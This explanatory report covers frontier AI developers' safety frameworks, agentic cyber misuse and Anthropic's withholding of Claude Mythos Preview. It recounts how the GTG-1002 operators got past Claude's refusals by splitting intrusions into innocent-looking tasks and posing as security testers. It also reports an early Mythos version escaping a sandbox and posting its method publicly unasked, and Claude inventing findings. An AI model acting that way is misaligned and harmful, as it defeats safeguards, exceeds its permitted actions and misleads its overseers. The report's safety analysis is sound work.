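Developers do not always choose the stricter category when they are unsure. Doubt had been enough for Anthropic to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter rules. But in February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, while admitting that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Crossing the threshold would have required a similar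 document, so the decision may have changed little in practice.

### What happens when competitors do less

A company that restricts a model loses customers to rivals that do not. All three developers have written clauses for this situation. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Its earlier policy had ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether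 other developers adopted similar ones.

Anthropic rebuilt its *Responsible Scaling Policy* around the problem. Under an older version, the company could deploy a model that was far enough below the thresholds, or one that had crossed a threshold if Anthropic had put the required safeguards in place. The third version, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own.

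Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one developer paused to build safeguards while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development, and the one that paused would fall behind in safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation had not yet arisen, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

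For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's recommendations for the industry differ from its own plans. It recommends that developers make it unlikely that even well-funded attackers could reliably jailbreak a model or misuse stolen weights. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of requests, and to share policy recommendations on early detection with governments. For the lower weapons threshold, it expects to meet its industry standard continuously, whatever its competitors do. The rewrite therefore kept the main safeguards against biological misuse on models already for sale.

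Anthropic still promises to delay development or deployment in two situations, both involving models past the research-automation threshold:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

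If a competitor instead introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it but does not promise to delay. It can also choose to pause in any other situation.

These promises do not cover the most likely case, in which several companies have comparable models and some of them are careless. They also take effect only if Anthropic has strong evidence about its rivals. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies, so the promises may never take effect. OpenAI describes the same difficulty in *People must remain in control of the future*, where it complains of making consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

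Before the rewrite, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) had raised a broader objection in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, warning that companies that measure their risk against competitors could weaken their standards together. If one company relaxes a safeguard because a rival has none, a third can cite both. Critics can also object that a commitment is worth little if the company can rewrite it once it becomes burdensome. Anthropic answers that it gave its reasons and keeps a public record of changes, which Stelling and colleagues consider necessary for telling a sensible revision from a retreat.

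Anthropic's argument is strongest when a rival already sells an equally capable model without safeguards. It is weaker when the rival is a few months behind, because defenders can use those months to prepare. Anthropic requires the board and the Trust to approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals. This is a real check because the two people who normally make the decision no longer have the final say.

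Companies sometimes choose caution even when it sets them back. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It now wants shared thresholds that any developer could pass only after demonstrating adequate safeguards for each one. It proposes measuring these thresholds partly by perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. Because perplexity reflects general ability, it would not be enough on its own to tell whether a model could help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Anthropic also thinks its industry recommendations would work best if third parties governed all the leading developers and judged their arguments.

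### Grading the frameworks

In December 2025, two months before Anthropic's rewrite, Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks of twelve companies. Their organisation, SaferAI, had derived a model framework from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They turned it into 65 weighted criteria and scored every company on each. With each of the 780 scores, they published the passages it was based on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

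Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere, a Canadian developer, last with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the overall score of an imaginary company that matched the group's best practice on every criterion.

| Area | What it covers | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown dangers | 16% | 47% |
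| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting acceptable risk and measurable thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Choosing safeguards and checking that they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Assigning decisions, oversight and audit | 20% | 75% |

No company scored as much as 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, though a company might reasonably reply that nobody yet knows how to set a numerical limit on the risk from AI. Low scores on governance are harder to excuse, because governance does not depend on new science and some companies already do much better. The gap between the median and the best practice was widest there. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, while Anthropic scored 75%. Most frameworks left unclear who had the final decision or a veto, and used phrases such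 as "may consider" for steps as serious as a pause in development.

Scores like these show whether a company has written down a commitment, how specific it is and how it compares with others. Repeating the exercise with the same criteria can also show whether a framework has become weaker. But Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company's documents may not match its conduct, that they graded the presence of commitments and not their quality, and that scoring involves subjective judgement. A score of 34% does not measure how much of the danger a company prevents. It also does not predict decisions well, since Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview even though it had no cyber threshold requiring it to.

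The criteria also favour one side of a disagreement. Stelling and colleagues want measurable thresholds with matching safeguards specified in advance, because outsiders can check them. Anthropic moved away from both, saying that its best tests changed often and that fixed lists of controls were too rigid. Even if Anthropic is right about the tests, it may still owe the public a way to tell when it has broken a promise.

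Legislators have begun to hold developers to their written frameworks. According to Stelling and colleagues, California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though what counts as a violation is unclear. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must submit their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI covers these legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) explained in May that its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also deals with SB-53 separately from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company with precise rules is easier to fine for breaking them, so such a law gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague unless it also sets minimum content for the frameworks.

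## 2025 to early 2026: why agents changed the case for restriction

Most thresholds that developers have written since 2023 describe how much a model helps a person who already intends harm. During 2025, developers began selling agents that could do much of the work themselves, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, a programming agent that runs commands on a computer. An agent lets the same person try more often, for less money, and with less skill and attention. Releasing one can therefore increase the danger even if its underlying model contains no new knowledge.

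### What the ability to act adds

Someone who attacks a company with a chatbot's help has to understand the chatbot's answer, adapt it to the target and work out why the first attempt failed. An agent can run a command, read the error message and try something else. The person still has to choose a target and recognise a success, but needs less expertise for the steps in between.

Hacking expertise has been scarce, which has protected most organisations. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, where attackers needed months of effort to get in and extract the data. Few targets are worth that much skilled work, so defenders have assumed that most attacks on ordinary organisations will be generic.

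Carlini, Nasr and colleagues explain this with a simple model in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025). An attack is worth the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building a way to exploit it. A program with 10,000 users is easier to attack than one with 10 million, but not 1,000 times easier, so criminals concentrate on popular programs. If AI cuts the cost of finding flaws, obscure programs become worth attacking too. AI could also let criminals tailor an attack to each victim, for example by searching stolen files for whatever that person would pay most to keep private.

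In May 2025, using language models to search large collections of emails for passwords was still expensive. Carlini and colleagues tested this on half a million emails from the energy company Enron. A model found about twice as many passwords as a standard data-protection tool, with fewer false alarms, but the search cost $60 to $100, compared with $1.50 for the standard tool. The researchers expected prices to fall.

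By December 2025, an AI agent was cheaper than a professional at penetration testing, which involves looking for ways into an organisation's network at its request. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) reported that an agent called ARTEMIS cost $18.21 an hour, or about $38,000 for a year of 40-hour weeks, while the average American tester earns about $125,000. ARTEMIS could pursue several leads at once by starting another agent in the background whenever a scan turned up something interesting. But it raised more false alarms than the human testers did and found one serious flaw only after the researchers gave it hints. The hourly cost covers running the AI but not paying anyone to check its findings.

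A small calculation shows why a mediocre agent can still be dangerous. The expected harm is the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the harm from a success. **All the figures below are invented for illustration.**

| Case | Attempts | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One criminal working by hand | 10 | 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
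| Only the chance of success changes | 10 | 20% | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Only the harm changes | 10 | 10% | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Only the number of attempts changes | 1,000 | 10% | $100,000 | $10 million |
| More attempts by a less capable agent | 1,000 | 1% | $100,000 | $1 million |

Perfect skill would multiply the criminal's expected harm by ten at most, because the chance of success can't exceed 100%, but there is no such limit on the number of attempts. In the last row, the agent is a tenth as likely as the criminal to succeed at each attempt, but its expected harm is ten times greater because it makes far more attempts.

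The table omits cost, which determines how many attempts are worth making. Suppose a success earns the criminal $20,000. If each attempt costs $2,000, one in ten has to succeed for the criminal to break even, but at $20 an attempt, one in a thousand is enough. Agents that work without supervision raise the number of attempts further, since one person can start many of them and leave them running.

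The calculation exaggerates the danger by treating every attempt as independent. A thousand attempts may all fail against the same defence, and a burst of activity attracts attention. But it does show that testing only whether a model is as good as an expert measures the chance of success and leaves out the number of attempts. It also shows how effective a safeguard has to be, since blocking 90% of the attempts in the fourth row would still leave $1 million of expected harm, ten times what the criminal could do by hand.

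### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic published the first detailed account of an AI agent carrying out most of a real espionage campaign. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It spent ten days investigating, banned accounts as it found them and notified the organisations affected.

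The group had built a program that connected Claude to ordinary security tools and divided each intrusion into small technical jobs that each looked legitimate. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude's trained refusals therefore failed even though Anthropic had not removed them. A safeguard that judges one request at a time is poorly suited to this method because the harm comes from combining the jobs.

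Based on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. At the busiest times it performed several operations a second, faster than a person could. In one example the agent spent one to four hours finding and testing a way in, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. People chose the targets and decided when to break in and which data to take.

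Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. These errors matter less to an attacker than they would to most businesses, because a false lead wastes a few minutes and one real success can make up for many of them.

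Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, qualified the account in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said that people built the framework, which was the hardest part. He thought the same campaign would have taken a team of about ten without the agent. On that estimate, the agent multiplied the labour of skilled people, which is weaker evidence that it could enable a beginner to carry out espionage.

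Outsiders could not check most of this. Anthropic's public report contained no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's computers, that others can use to look for the same intruder. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that without them organisations could not tell whether they had been victims. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont made a similar complaint and added that existing tools already detected the techniques in the report. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs.

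Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign. But she noted that nobody outside the company knew which tasks the AI had sped up and which ones ordinary tools could have done equally well. The report's figures don't measure this marginal risk, because an agent might do 90% of the work in an operation that older software could have automated almost as well.

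The attribution to China raised doubts too. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use an American company's model when the company was likely to notice. She suspected the hackers wanted to be seen.

SC Media said that evidence such as statements from victims or confirmation by a government agency would have strengthened the claims, but that its absence did not make them false. Even without such evidence, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) repeated Anthropic's findings in a letter of 26 November asking the company to testify. Anthropic was best placed to know what happened because it held the records of Claude's use. But it had an interest in how people understood the case, since it also sells Claude for defence. An outside body with access to the records could have tested the 80 to 90% figure without publishing anything useful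 to attackers.

Anthropic later published *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru and colleagues scored each account's risk based on the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. A user's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score. GTG-1002 received the maximum score, though it had used about as many different techniques as dozens of medium-risk users. Guru and colleagues attribute its higher score to the way it used an agent to chain the techniques together.

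These figures come from accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. Most users in the sample asked for help with preparation, such as writing malicious programs. Only 54 of the 832 used Claude to move between machines inside a victim's network.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Agents carried out or coordinated most of the cyber operations it describes, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. In one case, agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Anthropic chose the most notable cases and warns that they are not typical, so they do not show how common such operations are. It was reassuring that GTG-1002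 had to build its own framework, but these cases show that anyone can now download one that does much of the same work.

### How fast the ability grew

Known cases of misuse lag behind what models can do, since attackers need time to adopt new models and investigators need time to detect the misuse. Tests give earlier warning. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has tracked the length of cyber tasks that models can complete on their own, measured by the time a human expert would need. It published the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May 2026.

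The institute gives each model a set of self-contained tasks that involve finding and exploiting weaknesses. It measures a task's length by how long an expert takes to complete it. A model's time horizon is the estimated task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes under the test's conditions, though the model itself may take more or less time than that.

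In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time since late 2024 to 4.7 months. The first rate would multiply the horizon by about 2.8 in a year and the second by about 5.9. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends. In May AISI could not yet tell whether they marked a faster trend. In July it described their gains as some of the largest jumps it had observed.

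Several features of the test make the exact rate uncertain:

- Experts were timed on just over a third of the tasks. For the rest, UK AISI relied on experts' estimates of how long the work would take.
- Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. The newest models solved nearly all of these, so the test could no longer measure how much further they could go.
- Each model had a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that models process. This keeps the results comparable but understates what a model can do with more computing.
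- The trend rests on few models. Leaving out any one of them moves the February estimate only between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

UK AISI found a similar pace in METR's results for software tasks, which implied a doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024. This agreement makes it less likely that the cyber trend is an artifact of one set of tasks. But the tasks are self-contained exercises, and AISI does not claim to know how the results carry over to real networks with active defenders. It also says the trend cannot show when a model will reach a particular threshold.

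The trend therefore does little to justify restricting any one model, but it is a good reason to distrust old assessments, such as Kapoor and colleagues' February 2024 estimate that the cyber risk from open models was low. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a developer that tests a new model on last year's tasks may learn very little about how dangerous the model is.

### The trial in a biology laboratory

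A model that does well on tests may not be useful for physical work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial of whether chat models help beginners do the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They gave 77 of them the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 the internet without AI. The models ran without safety classifiers.

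Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025. They received goals and safety training but no instructions on how to do the work. The main outcome was whether they completed three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing an adeno-associated virus, the kind used in gene therapy. Staff judged the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

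Four people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, which fell just short of significance. People with AI tended to get further, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

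So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% to succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. At the success rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is good evidence against a very large benefit for the average beginner in mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

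The laboratory trial also bears on Anthropic's precautionary safeguards for Claude Opus 4, one of the models tested. Anthropic had found that Opus 4 helped people plan, but the trial suggests that better plans may not lead to much better laboratory work. This does not make the precaution unreasonable, since Anthropic did not have these results when it decided. The average result is also weak evidence about what an unusually able or persistent person could do, and such people matter most when one success could kill a great many people.

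Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case from the most advanced AI. Their participants used chat models, so they had to know what to ask, spot mistakes and do everything by hand. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners struggled to notice. An agent with specialised biology software could check a sequence before a person acted on it. Hong and colleagues also mention newer tools that make fewer such errors, but the trial cannot show how much either would help.

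Other obstacles would remain. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. The trial also provided a working laboratory and supplies, which a real attacker would have to obtain. An agent can retry a failed computer intrusion in seconds, but repeating a failed experiment takes days and more materials. Unless agents can control automated laboratory equipment, the argument that they can make many cheap attempts at once applies much more to hacking than to biology. Biological restrictions have to be justified mainly by the size of the possible harm.

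### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

After the GTG-1002 campaign, Anthropic explained why it continues to release models that people can misuse in this way. It said that the same abilities are crucial for defence, and that its own investigators had used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the campaign. Defenders can use agents to find flaws before attackers do, investigate alarms and respond to break-ins.

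Zhuo and colleagues go further and want defenders to build agents that are good at attacking. They argue that a realistic attack shows which of a system's flaws an attacker would use and in what order, which a list of flaws does not. They doubt that safeguards on commercial models will hold attackers back for long, because attackers can remove the safeguards from open-weight models or build their own agents. But they would still restrict access to the attacking agents, confining them to audited test networks and using the findings to train agents that only defend.

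It is hard to say whether attackers or defenders are ahead, partly because people use "offence-defence balance" to mean different things, such as the cost of an attack or the damage it does. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) recommends asking instead how AI shifts the balance. Attackers have a lasting advantage because a failed attack does them little harm, while defenders have to keep systems running as they fix them. Hospitals, for example, are slow to install fixes.

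*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested this in live contests where AI agents attacked and defended computer systems. When a defence counted as successful only if it also kept the service available, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the success of attackers and defenders. However, each contest lasted only 15 minutes, and the longer attacks often ran out of time. Real intruders can take days, as GTG-1002 did. The contests show that attackers do not always win, but the time limit gave defenders an advantage they would not have on most real networks.

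Defenders probably gain more when they get a capable agent first, own the code they are checking and can quickly send fixes to all their users. A large software company often meets these conditions. Attackers gain more when nobody maintains the software or users install fixes late, because criminals race to exploit a flaw once its fix is published. They also gain when defences depend on recognising known malware. Anthropic describes a suspected Russian espionage group whose agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it.

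*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the optimistic case for defence assumes organisations will invest in it. Some never do, and better tools for attackers leave those organisations worse off even if equally good defensive tools are on sale.

The outlook is worse in biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage and that AI may increase that advantage. A company can send a software fix to millions of machines overnight, but a vaccine must be developed, tested and manufactured before it protects anyone.

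Giving defenders an agent some months before everyone else makes more sense against hacking than against biological weapons. Even then, it protects only systems whose owners install fixes before attackers get an equally capable agent. A software company with its own security team may manage that, but a hospital with old equipment may not, and it will depend on its suppliers getting early access.

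## April to June 2026: Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but declined to sell it to the public. To give defenders such a head start, it let about 50 organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of the model, gives the model's skill at hacking as the main reason for restricting access. It was the first system card Anthropic had published for a model that it did not make generally available.

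### From internal use to the announcement

Early signs during training suggested that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. Before letting staff use it widely, Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing how an early version behaved, which it had not done for any previous model. Anthropic wanted assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems through unauthorised action, and the review did not address misuse. The early version passed, and staff began using it on 24 February.

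One day was a short time to assess such a model. In one test, a simulated user told an early version, already in internal use, to escape from a sandbox and send a message to the researcher. The model did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic says that all the severe incidents of this kind involved early versions that had not yet received some of its most effective training.

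Anthropic's tests also showed that the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to those who could repair them, in major operating systems and web browsers. The company concluded that giving everyone the model would help attackers as well as defenders, so it offered Mythos Preview to a small number of partners for defence. Some had already been using it for several weeks before the announcement.

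### A decision that no rule required

Anthropic states in a footnote to the system card that the decision to withhold the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". That policy addresses the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and has no threshold for hacking. Anthropic sets a much lower bar in a separate framework, written to comply with regulation, where it classes a single incident as catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. A large cyberattack could plausibly do that much damage.

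Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview against the policy's thresholds and found that catastrophic risk remained low. It expected the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons to stay low even if it released the model to everyone. It was unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold for known weapons, but judged that classifiers and other protections kept that risk very low. Under the policy, Anthropic could therefore probably have sold Mythos Preview to the general public with safeguards for biology and none for hacking.

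The system card does not name the person or body that decided to withhold the model; it attributes the decision only to "we". It gives the Responsible Scaling Officer the final say on how a new model changes the company's risk assessment, but that is a separate judgement made under the Responsible Scaling Policy.

Anthropic came closest to stating a criterion six weeks later. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the company was most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine these into a complete attack. They call this a primary reason for the limited release. The concern is sensible, but Anthropic did not say how much of this ability would be too much.

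Anthropic was willing to give up sales by withholding the model, even though no rule required it to. But it could have released the model to everyone without breaking a promise, and its policy did not require it to treat the next model the same way.

The policy did require Anthropic to publish a discussion of the risks when it publicly deployed a model so much more capable than its predecessors. Anthropic published one on 7 April, which critics argue was late because some of the world's largest software companies had already been using the model for weeks, and they count that as public deployment. Anthropic could answer that the general public had no access during those weeks, but the public had no access on 7 April either, and the system card still cites this duty when it introduces the discussion.

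A second rule, in the version of the policy then in force, gave Anthropic 30 days from the start of internal use if a model posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic took 42 days. In a separate report, it put the risk of misaligned behaviour by Mythos Preview at "very low, but higher than for previous models." It is unclear whether that risk counts as significant, and the policy did not say how soon Anthropic had to decide. This complaint is weaker than the one about partners. The delay probably did little harm, but the vague wording left Anthropic to judge whether it had met its own deadline.

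### What Anthropic's tests found

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small team at Anthropic used the model to look for zero-day vulnerabilities. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security flaw. The model worked as an agent, reading the code, running the program and testing its guesses. The team ran many copies at once, each assigned to a different file, and had another copy check whether the reported flaws were real and important.

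In this way they found thousands of flaws that they rated high or critical. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and would have let an attacker crash machines remotely. The search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000, and turned up several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

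Outsiders could check little of this in April, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired and Anthropic could not safely describe them. Instead, it published cryptographic hashes of some reports, which are short codes computed from the reports' contents. When Anthropic releases one of these reports, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the company already had the report in April, but until then outsiders cannot use the hash to verify what the report contains.

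Anthropic also hired security contractors to review 198 of the model's reports, and they agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports lower agreement in a smaller sample. Of 27 findings, 14 had a mismatched severity rating, and 13 of those ratings were too high.

An attacker who finds a flaw still needs an exploit that makes use of it. Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview could write exploits for Firefox 147, a version of the web browser in which its older model Claude Opus 4.6 had found flaws. It gave Mythos Preview 50 groups of crashes to start from, with five attempts at each. The model had to turn a crash into an exploit that ran its own code and copied a secret file. It succeeded in 181 of 250 attempts, or 72%, and gained partial control in 29 more. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in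 an earlier run of several hundred attempts.

Nearly all of the 181 successes relied on the same two flaws, which the model repeatedly picked as the most promising. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. It used four flaws in total, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

A real browser would have been much harder to attack. Mozilla had already fixed these flaws in Firefox 148, and the model did not have to find them. The test also left out several layers of defence, including the browser's process sandbox, which confines an attacker who has taken over one part of the program. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview also built an exploit that chained four flaws and escaped a browser's sandbox, but the only evidence they could offer was a hash.

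Another test started from about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs, and Anthropic graded the worst crash each model could cause on a scale from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and no higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5, full control of the program's execution, on ten targets. These programs had all the latest fixes, which makes the result more realistic than the Firefox test. But nobody was defending them, and the test involved taking over single programs in a laboratory, not breaking into an organisation.

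Anthropic's account of how its own engineers used Mythos Preview may matter most for misuse. Engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way to take over a machine remotely, left it running overnight and had a complete exploit in the morning. If ordinary criminals could do this, they would no longer need scarce expertise. But Carlini and colleagues do not say how often such attempts failed, and engineers at an AI company are not typical beginners.

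### UK AISI's simulated networks

UK AISI tested something closer to a complete attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step takeover of a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

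The model did not complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which includes computers that run industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary IT systems, so the failure is poor evidence about whether it could attack the industrial ones.

In May AISI tested a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some testers had used an early version, while Anthropic gave its partners the stronger one on 7 April, so the model had not necessarily improved since then. The first results therefore probably understated the model Anthropic was withholding, although with ten attempts for each version, some of the difference could be chance.

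The simulated networks had no active defenders and lacked common security tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access to them, but AISI could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Other outside testers, whose results appear in the system card, found that the model could not discover a new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

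These limits weaken any claim that Mythos Preview could break into any system, but they do less to undermine the case for restricting it, because many real organisations have weak defences.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's partner programme, Project Glasswing, had eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Maintainers of open-source software could apply through a separate programme.

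Under the terms, partners may use the model only for cybersecurity. They can look for flaws in their own code and in open-source code, test programs without seeing the source code, and run penetration tests. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the free use ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

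Anthropic monitors partners' cyber requests without blocking any. Its classifiers look for three kinds of request:

- **Prohibited uses**, such as developing computer worms, which almost never have a harmless purpose.
- **High-risk dual uses**, such as developing exploits, which defenders sometimes need but attackers could use to cause serious harm.
- **Dual uses**, such as looking for flaws, which are usually harmless.

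Anthropic planned to block all prohibited uses of a public model with strong cyber skills, and to block high-risk dual uses in many or most cases. It could be more lenient in Glasswing because it had vetted the users. It was stricter about biology, where it kept its classifiers in place and controlled who could get an exemption.

This arrangement suits defenders, who often have to build an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. But it means that preventing cyber misuse depends almost entirely on the choice of partners and on monitoring. A careful company can still have a dishonest employee or a stolen password, and then nothing would stop a harmful request before the model answered it.

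### Whether other models could do the same

Withholding Mythos Preview reduces misuse only if attackers cannot get the same help elsewhere, and critics soon claimed that they could. The best-known test is in Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, published by AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws. Fort gave eight small or cheap models two of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens, recognised the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Only one fully explained the subtler OpenBSD flaw, and another was partly right.

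Fort had done much of the search for the models by giving each one the faulty function on its own, with an explanation of the function's role. The OpenBSD prompt also hinted at the kind of error to look for. Others then tried giving models less help, or a different kind. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, described its test in *Needles and haystacks*. Vidoc Security described another attempt in *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models*. APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, published an account of a third, *Finding zero days with any model*, in August 2026.

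| Test | Models | What the models received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | Eight small or cheap models | The faulty function, with context and hints | All eight found the FreeBSD flaw; one fully explained the OpenBSD flaw |
| Semgrep | Three leading models and two open-weight competitors, eight runs each | The whole file and a plain request | No fully correct account of the OpenBSD flaw |
| Vidoc Security | GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 | Code in sections, within a standard review process | At least one model reproduced three of five findings; the other two only partly |
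| APNIC | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1 | A process built specially for finding flaws | Reproduced Anthropic's findings and discovered new flaws |

Semgrep's test is the most like Anthropic's own, in which each copy of Mythos Preview also began with one file and a short request. The models Semgrep tested failed even though they were told which file to look at. But Anthropic ran its model about a thousand times across OpenBSD, so a few of its successes may have come from the number of attempts. Eight runs are too few to show that an older model would never find the flaw.

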